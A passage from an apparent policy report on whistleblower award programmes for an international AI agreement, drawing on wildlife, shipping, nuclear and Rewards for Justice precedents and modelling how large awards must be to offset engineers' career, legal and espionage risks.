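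The agencies barely used these powers. GAO asked the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which share enforcement, for every award they had paid under the wildlife laws between fiscal years 2007 and 2017. The agencies found 27, worth $205,500 in total, with an average of about $7,600 and a maximum of $40,000. They couldn't guarantee the list was complete because their records were poor, but officials at both agencies agreed that awards had not been a priority. The Fish and Wildlife Service opened more than 7,000 investigations in fiscal year 2016 and reported paying no awards that year.

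Lack of money doesn't explain this, since the Service's reward account held about $7 million at the start of fiscal year 2017. Most of the agencies' web pages didn't mention awards, partly because officials feared getting more tips than they could follow up. Agents also had little idea how much to offer. One agent asked for $10,000 for a source who had exposed a major trafficker, but his supervisor cut it to $1,000, and the agent didn't know why.

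The agencies mostly used awards to thank people who had already come forward. A courier who exposed a ring smuggling turtles and other reptiles received $5,000, and a source who reported illegal scallop fishing received $20,000. Neither knew at first that an award was possible, so the money can't have persuaded them to make their first report.

By July 2020, the agencies had carried out all seven of GAO's recommendations. They improved their records, advertised awards, and gave Fish and Wildlife agents factors to consider when setting award amounts. GAO closed the recommendations because of these new procedures, without evidence that the changes had brought in more tips.

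The shipping law leaves just as much to official discretion as the wildlife laws do, since a judge can choose not to make an award. The main difference seems to be that prosecutors in shipping cases regularly ask for awards, usually the maximum, and judges usually agree. An AI programme shouldn't count on its officials doing the same. A guaranteed minimum and a duty to advertise awards would be safer, particularly in the early years, when engineers would have no past awards to look up.

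### Would the shipping model work for AI?

The United States can use awards to enforce MARPOL because foreign ships need its ports, the shipowners are private companies that can pay fines, and a sailor can photograph a magic pipe (a bypass used to discharge oily waste illegally). The ship also brings the whistleblower to the country that pays the award. These conditions hold to very different degrees for an AI developer, a chip reseller and a state laboratory.

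A large AI developer is the best match. It has no ship to detain, but it may need foreign customers, chips and data centres, so a country could refuse it access to the local market until it posted a bond. An implementing law could also adapt the Oil Record Book by requiring every developer selling in the country to file a record of the computation used to train each model. A false record would then be an offence in that country, wherever the training took place. Like the Lacey Act, the law could also ban the sale of any model trained in breach of another country's implementing law.

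Such a developer could also pay the fine, and an award of half the $300 million fine in the earlier revenue-based example would be $150 million. Evidence is a bigger problem. An engineer can photograph a hidden data centre, but an illegal training run inside a declared one mostly leaves computer logs, which are easier to fake or destroy than physical evidence such as an oil-covered pump. Investigators would want to check the logs against power records or the model itself. The approach also gives foreign authorities little leverage over a developer that sells only at home or keeps the illegal model for its own use.

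The evidence against a chip reseller is probably the best of the three. Chips have serial numbers and travel with invoices and customs papers, so a warehouse worker can photograph the numbers and the papers. A reseller may have no money to pay a fine, so the law could make the shipment of chips liable for it, just as a ship is liable for its owner's fine. Authorities could then hold the shipment as security.

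This works only if the tip arrives while the chips are in a cooperating country. Ships keep returning to port, so Lopez could still report months after the first dumping he saw. Smuggled chips may make the journey only once, and after that the authorities may find just an empty office. A reseller's staff would therefore need a quick way to report and an agency able to stop a shipment within days.

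A state laboratory meets almost none of the conditions. It need not sell anything abroad, and its government is unlikely to pay a fine imposed by a foreign court. The US shipping law lets officials refer a case to the country where a ship is registered, but for a state laboratory the equivalent country would be the violator. MARPOL avoids this problem by exempting warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. Decades of shipping awards therefore provide no evidence that paying informants can expose a state's own breach.

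An engineer in a state laboratory might still have evidence as good as Lopez's, such as photographs showing the serial numbers of undeclared chips. But while Lopez only had to wait for the Coast Guard to come aboard, the engineer would have to get the photographs to a foreign government or the treaty body, and might have to leave the country to collect the award.

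## Government rewards for information on foreign weapons programmes

The United States already offers foreigners money for information about other governments' nuclear, missile and drone programmes, the kind of information an engineer in a state laboratory could report. It pays them from public funds, so payment does not depend on fining the violator first. These payments are rewards under US law, but the governments being reported on tend to call them espionage, and an AI award programme aimed at states would face the same accusation.

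### The nuclear rewards law

In 1955 the US Congress passed a law to reward people who expose illegal nuclear weapons. The current version is in the US Code chapter *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Information Rewards*. It rewards original information about an atomic weapon, plutonium or enriched uranium that someone has illegally brought into the United States, made or acquired there, or exported from there. It also covers information about attempts and conspiracies to do these things.

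The Attorney General decides whether such a person qualifies for a reward and how much they get, up to $500,000. No court can review the decision, so a reward is not guaranteed, even though the wording is "shall be rewarded". The President must also approve any reward of $50,000 or more.

Until 1974 a board decided on these rewards, using criteria written into the law. Congress then gave the job to the Attorney General, removed the criteria and ruled out court review. The older arrangement looks better for an AI agreement, because an engineer risking prison needs some idea of how officials will judge the claim.

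The ceiling is still $500,000, the amount set in 1955, when it bought about as much as $6 million does now. A treaty is usually harder to amend than a statute, so an AI agreement should index its award amounts to inflation.

The law also lets the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the head of US intelligence jointly grant permanent residence to a foreigner whose information earns a reward, and to that person's immediate family. Offering both makes sense, because money is of little use to someone who has to stay within reach of the government they reported.

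The law's main limitation is geographical. A secret plutonium plant in another country falls outside it unless the case has some link to American territory. An AI version with the same limit would reward a report of chips illegally exported from the United States, but not a report of a hidden data centre full of chips made elsewhere.

### Rewards for Justice

The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, which dates from 1984, is best known for offering rewards for information about terrorists, but it also covers some government weapons programmes. The US Code's *Department of State rewards program* section defines terrorism to include any act that substantially helps a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire a nuclear explosive, or nuclear material outside international safeguards. Information that helps prevent or frustrate such an act can earn a reward even if nobody goes to prison.

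The Secretary of State has sole discretion over most rewards and must personally approve any above $100,000. The Attorney General must also agree when the matter falls under US criminal law. The normal ceiling is $25 million, although the Secretary can exceed it to fight terrorism. As with the nuclear law, courts cannot review the decision.

The department must report each payment to Congress within 30 days, including who received it and why the information mattered, but it can classify the report. Member countries would want evidence that a treaty programme pays real people for real information, and a similar confidential report to a few trusted auditors could provide it without exposing anyone.

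Government employees, including foreign ones, can't claim a reward for information they provide "in the performance" of their official duties. This probably excludes a police officer who passes on a tip as part of the job, but it should not exclude a government engineer who secretly contacts the State Department, since doing so isn't part of the engineer's duties. This rule suits violations by governments better than the wildlife agencies' blanket exclusion of foreign officials.

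The law may already allow rewards for reporting chip smugglers, although it does not mention AI. It covers transnational organised crime, which it defines to include any cross-border offence committed for material gain and punishable by at least four years in prison. Criminal export violations can carry up to 20 years. The State Department could therefore probably offer up to $25 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of a smuggler who operates mainly outside the United States. This would avoid one problem with the Senate's chips bill, because the whistleblower could be paid even if the smuggler had no money.

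A secret government training run is harder to fit into the existing reward categories because it may break no criminal law and make nobody any money. Congress would probably have to add a new category, as it did for state-backed hacking in 2017, foreign election interference in 2021, hostage-taking in 2022 and stolen government assets in 2024.

### What the United States is offering to pay for

On 6 November 2026, Rewards for Justice offered up to $20 million, and possibly relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran*, the offer covers facilities, equipment and personnel, including scientists, and any movement of these. People can send tips through the messaging services Signal and Telegram or the anonymous browser Tor.

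The State Department's justification for its reward would easily carry over to an AI agreement. Gulf News' *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reports that the department cited Iran's failure to comply with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had lost track of how many centrifuges and other key components Iran was making and holding. If inspectors similarly lost track of a country's AI chips, a tip could help locate them.

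The department did not explain what information would earn the full $20 million. An Iranian engineer who knows the location of one workshop cannot tell whether that information is worth $20 million or $50,000. A fixed award schedule would remove much of that uncertainty.

Many of the other offers concern a weapons programme's money and suppliers. The US State Department's *Rewards for Justice* (2025) announcement offered up to $15 million for information about four Chinese nationals, whom it accused of using front companies to buy American electronics with military uses for suppliers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Offers $15 Million Reward for Information Leading to IRGC Drone Network* (2026) reports that Rewards for Justice offered the same amount for information to help disrupt the finances of an Iranian drone maker. The National's *US widens reward offer for information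 on company aiding Iran's missile programme* (2026) reports that in July it added two employees to an existing offer about a company that helps Iran's missile programme.

VOA's *North Korea Ship-to-Ship Transfers* describes a reward of up to $5 million for information that disrupts the finances of people supporting North Korea's weapons programmes. One target is the tankers that secretly transfer oil to North Korean ships at sea, often after switching off their tracking signals. The Korea Daily's *U.S. Posts $15M Reward in North Korea Counterfeit Tobacco Scheme* reports that a separate State Department programme for organised crime offered up to $15 million for tips that help authorities arrest or convict seven North Koreans, whom the department accused of funding weapons by selling counterfeit tobacco.

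These offers may target suppliers partly because their staff are easier to reach. A bookkeeper in Hong Kong or a sailor on a foreign tanker can contact the United States far more safely than a missile engineer in Pyongyang can. Similarly, a bounty programme for AI violations would probably receive reports of a state's chip purchases well before it received any from inside the state's laboratories.

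As of early December 2026, Rewards for Justice does not appear to have made any offer about AI chips. The nearest equivalent is its offer for information on the four Chinese buyers. The government does prosecute chip smugglers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the October arrest of a technology company's owner charged with smuggling servers containing American AI chips to China.

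### What the money has bought

Rewards for Justice says it has paid more than $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984. That is an average of roughly $2 million each, a tenth of the headline figure in the Iran offer. A few very large payments raise this average considerably. In its first 20 years, to October 2004, the programme paid out about $57 million, of which $30 million was for the information that led US forces to Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay.

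A reward offer can never lead to a payment, and a payment can go to someone who would have come forward anyway. The table separates these outcomes for some well-known cases.

| Target | Offered | Paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter, 1953 | $100,000 to the first pilot to deliver one | $100,000 | A pilot delivered one but had not heard of the offer |
| Uday and Qusay Hussein, 2003 | $15 million each | $30 million | A tip led US forces to both men |
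| Saddam Hussein, 2003 | $25 million | No known payment | Interrogations led US forces to him |
| Osama bin Laden, until 2011 | $27 million | No known payment | US intelligence traced him through a courier |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2026 | Up to $20 million | Not public | Not public |

During the Korean War, in Operation Moolah, American aircraft dropped leaflets promising $50,000 to any pilot who defected with a MiG-15, and another $50,000 to the first. No Kum-sok, a North Korean pilot, landed one near Seoul in September 1953, about two months after the armistice. American test pilots learned a lot from the aircraft. But No said that he had wanted to escape for years and knew nothing about the money, so his case is poor evidence that the offer encouraged defection.

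No Kum-sok's defection shows why equipment is such good evidence, since nobody needed a panel to decide whether he had brought a MiG. An engineer can't take a data centre across a border, but a few undeclared chips with their serial numbers might serve a similar purpose.

South Korea has offered North Korean defectors money for intelligence for decades. In 2017 it raised the maximum reward for valuable intelligence from 250 million won to 1 billion won, then about $860,000. A defector who arrived with a warship or fighter aircraft could receive the same amount. The increase suggests that officials thought the old sums were too low, but it doesn't show how many people defected for the money, and defectors usually have many other reasons to leave.

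The search for Uday and Qusay Hussein is much stronger evidence in favour of paying rewards. The United States offered $15 million for each brother in early July 2003 and found them both less than three weeks later. The US State Department's *Rewards for Justice* (2004) statement calls the programme "directly responsible" for the information. The department was praising its own programme, but the timing and the size of the payment make the claim believable.

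That success came under unusually favourable conditions. American troops occupied the country and could act on the tip immediately, and they only had to find two famous men in a house. Confirming that a building contains an illegal training run is harder, and a treaty body would have no army to secure the building. The United States also offered Iraqis money for information about weapons of mass destruction that year. Iraq had no stockpiles, so the offer could attract invented reports of them but not true ones.

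The larger rewards offered for finding Saddam Hussein and bin Laden apparently went unclaimed. Ideastream Public Media's *Who Gets The $27 Million Reward Offered For Bin Laden's Capture?* (2011) raised the possibility that no one would collect the bin Laden reward immediately after his death. The people who know where such a man is hiding are often loyal to him or afraid of his followers. A state that chooses a small, loyal staff for a secret AI project would have the same protection, and $25 million might not persuade any of them to report it.

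### Why the other side calls it espionage

Iran reacted to the $20 million offer within days. Press TV's *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster, portrayed the offer as a search for accomplices in attacks on the country's scientists. The New Indian Express' *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026) reports that Iran called it "repugnant and regrettable". On 10 November Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the United Nations and the IAEA asking them to condemn the offer. According to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026), Araghchi argued that it could endanger nuclear workers and undermine safeguards.

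The complaint has some substance, though a government accused of hiding nuclear work would make it whether or not it had merit. The two countries had been at war for eight months, and President Trump was still talking about striking a suspected nuclear site. CBS News' *U.S. offers $10 million reward, chance to relocate for information* reports that in March the same programme had offered up to $10 million for the whereabouts of ten Iranian leaders. A tip could lead to an American or Israeli strike, and an engineer who wanted inspectors to visit a site might refuse to help anyone bomb it while colleagues were inside.

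An AI award programme should therefore pay for information about chips, facilities and training runs, and never for scientists' home addresses or movements. This restriction would lose some useful leads, but inspectors can ask for a list of staff once they know where the laboratory is, and engineers would have less reason to fear that a report could get their friends killed.

Punishment is the more direct threat. A state can treat any contact with a foreign award programme as spying, and many states punish spying with long prison sentences or death. The state may also punish people the informant left behind. Another defector later told No Kum-sok that North Korea had executed five of his comrades and commanders after he fled.

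A state can also offer its own rewards. In 2017 the city of Beijing began offering residents 10,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $72,000 at the time) for reports of foreign spying. National rules in 2022 set rewards from 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000. These sums are far smaller than $20 million, but a counter-reward doesn't have to match the original, because a colleague who denounces an engineer takes almost no risk, gets official approval and can spend the money openly.

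Suppose an engineer expects a $10 million award for a successful report and sees a 20% chance of getting caught first. If a counter-reward persuades colleagues to watch more closely and raises that chance to 40%, the expected award falls from $8 million to $6 million. Raising the award to about $13.3 million would bring the expected award back to $8 million, but the engineer's chance of prison or execution would still have doubled. Once a counter-reward exists, spending on a safer reporting channel will probably do more good than raising the award.

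Counter-rewards also have drawbacks for the state that offers them. Colleagues who can earn money by denouncing each other may make false accusations, and a research project runs badly when its staff distrust each other. Mark Clark, who commanded United Nations forces in Korea, believed that Operation Moolah disrupted enemy flying even before any pilot defected, though other explanations, including the weather, are possible. Still, an award could slow a secret AI project even if nobody claims it, by forcing managers to screen staff more carefully and share less information with them.

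### Would a treaty clause answer the objection?

The idea of having citizens help check arms agreements goes back at least to 1958, when Seymour Melman and colleagues at Columbia University studied "inspection by the people", in which citizens would help inspectors by reporting secret arms production. If every government had agreed to such reports in advance, none could easily call them a hostile act by a rival.

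The treaty clause would have to make it lawful to report a suspected breach to the treaty body and to accept an award for doing so. Each implementing law would then need a matching exception to the country's secrecy and espionage laws. The ban on retaliation in MIRI's draft covers reporting but not accepting an award, so a government could still prosecute an engineer for taking foreign money.

The treaty body should also pay the award. Money from the State Department would look like American espionage even if the treaty allowed it, particularly when the same programme was offering millions for the location of the country's leaders. An award from a body that both countries had joined, in an amount both had accepted, would be much harder to portray as espionage.

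The hardest part to negotiate may be that such a clause would have to apply equally to every country. The treaty body would have to be allowed to advertise awards to engineers at American national laboratories and pay them for exposing a secret American project. The United States prosecutes people who give national defence secrets to foreigners, and many members of Congress would strongly oppose an exception. But if the United States refused one, China could reasonably conclude that the clause was meant to recruit Chinese engineers as informants.

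The clause could make the exception tolerable by protecting only the information needed to show a breach. For example, an engineer could reveal the number of chips at a military site, but not the weapons designs stored on them. Governments would argue about borderline cases, and an engineer might have to decide without a lawyer what to leave out. A good-faith rule would help by keeping engineers legally protected if they make an honest mistake.

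A well-written clause would do little to restrain a government that had decided to cheat. The government could charge the engineer with corruption or theft, or hold the trial in secret. If other countries learned of the arrest, the clause would still make the arrest itself a breach and give them a clear legal basis for offering asylum. It would also protect people in countries that mostly obey their own laws, where a prosecutor would have to explain to a judge why the exception did not apply.

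The clause would not bind a country that never joined the agreement. Member governments could still offer rewards for information about that country's AI projects, much as the United States does with Iran, but the country would treat anyone who responded as a spy.

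## How large an award must be to cover career and legal costs

A $10 million award looks generous beside the salary of almost anyone who might claim it. Whether it is large enough to make an engineer report depends on what the engineer could lose, how likely the programme is to pay and how long it takes. Reporting pays when

*p* × *W* / (1 + *r*)^*T* + *M* ≥ *C*

Here *W* is the award, *p* is the chance of receiving it and *T* is the wait in years. The discount rate, *r*, is how much less a payment is worth to the engineer for each year of waiting. *M* is the dollar value the engineer places on doing the right thing, and *C* is the total cost of reporting, including lost pay and legal fees.

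Suppose *C* is $5 million, *M* is zero and *r* is 5%. If the engineer has a 20% chance of being paid after seven years, the award must be about $35 million. At 5% a year, $5 million today is equivalent to about $7 million in seven years, and dividing that by 20% gives about $35 million. With a 50% chance of being paid after two years, about $11 million is enough.

Most of that difference comes from the chance of payment. Raising the chance alone from 20% to 50% cuts the award needed from $35 million to $14 million, while shortening the wait alone from seven years to two cuts it only to $28 million. Delay matters more to someone who has lost a salary and needs money now. At a discount rate of 15%, the award would have to be about $66.5 million with a 20% chance of payment after seven years.

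The engineer won't keep the whole award either. Whistleblowers' lawyers often work for 30–40% of it, and the United States taxes awards as income. If the lawyer takes 30% and the rest is taxed at 40%, the engineer keeps 42 cents of each dollar.

| Chance of payment | Wait | Award needed before deductions | Award needed with lawyer and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 years | $35 million | $84 million |
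| 50% | 7 years | $14 million | $34 million |
| 20% | 2 years | $28 million | $66 million |
| 50% | 2 years | $11 million | $26 million |

The last column treats the $5 million as a loss after tax. If it is mostly salary that the engineer would have paid tax on, the tax on the award and the tax on the salary roughly cancel out, and only the lawyer's share matters. The $84 million then falls to about $50 million, and the $26 million to about $16 million.

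Federal tax law lets whistleblowers deduct their lawyers' fees from awards under the SEC, CFTC and IRS programmes, but Congress would probably have to add a new AI programme to the list. Otherwise the engineer could owe tax on the lawyer's share of the award, and the $84 million would rise to $117 million.

*M*, the value the engineer places on doing the right thing, can matter as much as any of these factors. If *M* is $3 million, the award needed in the slowest case falls from $35 million to $14 million, before deductions. An engineer whose *M* is larger than *C* would report without an award. Awards change the decision of people who would like to report but can't afford to.

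### What an AI engineer could lose

The best recent figures on pay come from two non-profit groups that want stronger whistleblower laws. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) puts median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity (shares or similar rights). These figures are based on what employees reported about their own pay, so they are only a rough guide.

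Equity vests, or becomes the employee's property, over several years. An employee who is fired normally loses any unvested equity, and even vested shares in a private company may be hard to sell without the company's help. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

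Kokotajlo's case is evidence of a threat to take the money, not of a final loss. It is also rare evidence of how large *M* can be. He had no prospect of an award, so if he expected to lose all $2 million, speaking freely must have been worth at least that much to him.

The largest cost is probably the income lost through exclusion from the industry. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* cites a study by Tanya Marcum and Jacob Young in which 69% of whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or been forced to retire, and 64% said they had been blacklisted. The center campaigns for awards, and the figures are not specific to AI. But only a few companies train the largest models and many of their researchers know one another, so the companies could easily keep an informal blacklist that would be hard to prove.

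The table below estimates *C* for an engineer on the median salary, assuming a year without work. In the two worse cases, the engineer then spends 19 years in a software job paying $250,000 a year, $307,000 less than before. The engineer's unvested shares have also gained $500,000 since the company granted them. The legal fees are guesses, but a trade-secret case that goes to trial can easily cost a defendant more than $1 million.

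| Cost | Returns to AI after a year | Shut out of AI | Shut out, sued and stripped of vested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without work | $0.56 million | $0.56 million | $0.56 million |
| Lower pay afterwards, discounted at 5% | None | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| Gains on unvested shares | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Vested shares | None | None | $2 million |
| Legal fees | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $1.8 million |
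| **Total cost** | **$1.2 million** | **$5.1 million** | **$8.6 million** |
| Award needed, 20% chance after 7 years | $8 million | $36 million | $60 million |
| Award needed, 50% chance after 2 years | $3 million | $11 million | $19 million |

These awards are before the lawyer's share is deducted. They also leave out a cost that no ban on retaliation can remove, because exposing an employer may reduce the value of the engineer's own shares. If the engineer holds $5 million in vested shares and the scandal cuts their price by 30%, the engineer loses $1.5 million even if the company never retaliates.

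For the most sought-after researchers, *C* may be too large for any award to cover. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* mentions a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone giving up that much would need about $700 million from the slow programme.

A programme doesn't need the star researcher to come forward. A security guard or an electrician at a hidden data centre could report its location, even with little knowledge of the training algorithm. Such a worker might lose only $200,000 by reporting, and would need an award of $1.4 million even from the slow programme. An award schedule that pays the same amount to anyone who exposes the site will therefore appeal most to people with ordinary salaries.

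### Trade secrets and classified projects

Internal documents that a whistleblower hands over may contain trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The provision does not mention foreign governments or international organisations.

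An engineer could safely send a file to the Commerce Department but might be sued for sending the same file to the treaty body. Criminal trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison. The award might make the engineer's position worse, because a prosecutor could argue that the engineer took the files for money. An implementing law should add the treaty body to the list of protected recipients and state that claiming an award is not evidence of theft.

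The risk is greater when the project is classified. Unauthorised disclosure of US defence information can bring 10 years in prison, and giving it to a foreign government can bring a much longer sentence. If an engineer would pay $30 million to avoid prison and puts the chance of going at 10%, that adds $3 million to *C* and $21 million to the award needed from the slow programme. Some people would not accept that risk for any amount of money, so the formula has no solution for them.

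### Why a long shot is so expensive

The formula values a 20% chance of $25 million the same as $5 million in cash, but a person deciding whether to give up a career would probably prefer the cash. Economists often model this caution by assuming that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so losing a sum of money lowers wellbeing by more than gaining the same sum would raise it.

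Suppose an engineer has $6 million, counting savings and future earnings, and reporting would cost $5 million. With a 50% chance of payment and no delay, the original formula gives an award of $10 million. Under the more cautious assumption, the award must be $35 million, or about $7.8 billion if the chance of payment is only 20%.

The $7.8 billion figure shows that a programme cannot make up for a poor chance of payment just by advertising a bigger prize. The engineer mainly fears ending up with $1 million and no career, and a larger award would not change that outcome. The figure should not be taken literally, and a strong moral motive would reduce it.

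Paying some of the money early reduces the award needed. If the engineer is guaranteed $3 million regardless of the case's outcome, the additional award needed, at a 20% chance of receiving it, falls from $7.8 billion to about $26 million. A programme could provide the guaranteed money as replacement salary and legal fees once it judges a tip credible. Paying only for documented losses would also give a forger with no job to lose little to gain.

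### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

A law against retaliation reduces *C*. Each dollar removed from *C* lowers the award needed by about $7 in the slow programme and by $2.20 even in the fast one. Such protection is therefore an unusually cheap way to make a given award sufficient.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager with authority to act.

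Employers could not fire, demote, threaten or blacklist workers for reporting violations. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, sue the employer in federal court. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include lawyers' fees. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

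Double back pay may be less generous than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. If cash makes up 43–56% of an engineer's pay, doubling only the cash gives 86–112% of the total pay the engineer lost. The engineer might recover the missing equity as damages, but would have to persuade a judge that shares in a private company had a definite value. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity explicitly, which would be a simple improvement.

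Back pay also does little for someone if every other laboratory quietly declines to hire them. The bill bans blacklisting, but the engineer would have to show that the old employer was behind it. Even when a company openly fires someone, the reason can be unclear. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. The bill would help in such cases because a worker would only have to show that reporting was a contributing factor.

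Workers on visas face a more immediate problem, because they can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint is pending. A foreign engineer would probably value this more than a distant chance of a large award, and it would cost the government almost nothing.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no awards. The National Whistleblower Center's campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, explains that Congress typically offers awards when it sets overarching standards for an industry, which it has not yet done for AI. An AI employee might still earn an award from the SEC if the employer broke securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology. A law implementing an AI agreement would set overarching standards for AI, so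 it would be the natural place for an award programme.

Such a law could borrow most of the bill's protections, but it should also protect reports to an international organisation. The bill does not list such organisations among the protected recipients, so an engineer who went straight to the treaty body might have no protection.

An award program would also need to deal with contracts that discourage reporting. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes a letter from whistleblowers to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up any whistleblower compensation. OpenAI says it has since fixed them. If such a clause were enforceable, *W* would be zero whatever the award schedule. The SEC already bans agreements that impede reports to it, even if no one has tried to enforce them, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to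 an $18 million penalty. The AI bill only makes the clauses unenforceable, so an engineer who doesn't know that may still be deterred from reporting.

Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

### Givati's model of the optimal reward

The reporting formula gives the smallest award that would persuade one particular person to report, but a government wants to know the smallest award that would prevent the violation. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) uses an economic model to answer this question for the IRS and SEC programmes.

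In the model, the award needed depends on the violator's gain relative to the sanction, the whistleblower's personal cost, and the chances that true and false reports succeed. Suppose, for example, that a violation would earn a company $100 million and the sanction is $400 million. The company will comply if it expects at least a 25% chance of being caught.

In a simple example, one employee knows about a violation. The company doesn't know what reporting would cost the employee, but considers every amount from zero to $10 million equally likely. True reports succeed half the time, so a $10 million award is worth $5 million on average to the employee, who reports if the cost is lower than that. The company therefore faces a 50% chance of being reported and a 25% chance of being caught.

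- If the company's gain doubles to $200 million, it will hold back only if the chance of being caught is 50%. The award must double to $20 million so that the employee always reports.
- If the employee's possible cost doubles, to anything from zero to $20 million, the award must also be $20 million.
- If true reports succeed only a quarter of the time, the award must be $40 million. The employee is less willing to report, and each report is less likely to work.

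The last case is another reason to spend money on investigators before raising awards. Givati also finds, less intuitively, that awards should rise when false reports are more likely to succeed. A company that may be punished even if it obeys the law has less incentive to obey it. A bigger award restores some of that incentive because it encourages true reports more than false ones.

Under this model, minor violations can require larger awards than serious ones, because their penalties are often so light that only a high chance of detection would deter anyone. Givati noted that the IRS and SEC rules for setting awards included none of the model's main factors. He also suggested that young employees of a start-up may need larger awards than older workers at a car manufacturer, because they have more of their careers to lose. Many AI researchers are young and work at start-ups.

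The abstract of Givati's earlier article, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), describes a nonmonotonic relationship, in which the optimal award rises over some range of the whistleblower's costs and falls over another. It probably falls because, when reporting becomes expensive enough, a government does better to spend the money on something else. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* credits this article with showing that the optimal award rises with cost, and argues that AI awards should be high partly for this reason. But the simple upward relationship comes from the 2017 model, which assumes that the government wants to use whistleblowers to deter the violation.

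The model also relies on fines, which may not deter AI violations. If a company expects to gain $100 million from an illegal training run and the maximum fine is $1 million, the fine won't deter it even if detection is certain, no matter how large the whistleblower's award is. A state seeking a military advantage may not care about a fine of any size. Whistleblowers are still useful in these cases if their reports let other countries stop the project, because the violator then loses the expected gain.

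### What limits the award when there is no sanction

An award larger than the sanction would invite fraud. As *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* points out, a company and a whistleblower could agree to break the law, pay the sanction, collect the award and split the surplus. With a $10 million fine and a $35 million award, they would have $25 million to share. Setting the award as a percentage of the fine avoids this automatically.

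Even an award at the usual maximum of 30% can be too little to cover an engineer's costs. To pay $84 million at that rate, a programme would have to collect a fine of $280 million. A fine of 3% of revenue on a developer earning $10 billion would be just large enough, but most fines would be too small. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* therefore recommends a higher percentage for AI whistleblowers unless fines are large enough for the usual percentage to suffice. At 60%, a $140 million fine would fund the same award, and the company would still lose far too much for collusion to make sense.

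The ceiling on awards is meant to make collusion unprofitable, so a better limit than the sanction is everything the violator loses when someone exposes the breach. When a state breaks the agreement, the sanction is usually zero, and a literal reading of the ceiling would rule out any award. The violator's losses include chips that inspectors seize or place under monitoring, and money already spent on a project that has to stop. A government would not sacrifice a $300 million cluster to help an engineer collect $10 million. Chips that the owner can still sell or use freely should not count, because the owner has lost only secrecy.

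This limit is a serious problem for small breaches. Seventeen H100s, one more than MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, cost about $500,000. A flat $10 million award for reporting any undeclared cluster would make it worthwhile to buy the chips, hide them and have a friend report them. Capping the award at half of what the owner loses would prevent that, but an honest engineer who might give up $5 million by reporting would get at most $250,000. The gap is even wider for banned research on eight chips.

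The programme could close much of this gap by paying for the engineer's losses separately from the award. If it replaced the salary confirmed by tax records and paid legal bills directly, there would be no large surplus for two conspirators to divide. The capped award would then be a modest bonus. For small breaches, this is probably the only arrangement that is both safe and large enough.

Penalties can also help control fraudulent reports. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) finds that severe retaliation calls for both larger awards and tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports. The model also requires courts accurate enough to tell honest reports from dishonest ones. A treaty body has no courts, and the accused state could easily use its own to jail an honest engineer, so a country outside the dispute would have to try the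 case.

Some economists see reasons to limit awards even without collusion. In Masaki Iwasaki's model, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), employees can warn their employer before a crime takes place, but they lose the chance of an award if the employer listens. Once the award is large enough, most employees prefer to keep quiet and report the crime later. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes another model, in which managers stop telling staff about problems when awards are very large, so fewer people can fix or report them.

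Both effects would matter at an AI company, where an engineer who notices that a planned run exceeds the limit could have it stopped before it starts. They would matter much less in a secret state project, because its leaders ordered the breach and already share as little information as they can. Neither model gives a dollar figure at which the harm begins.

De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, write that employers may hire less capable people because they seem unlikely to report violations. When a lawful company does this, it wastes talent.

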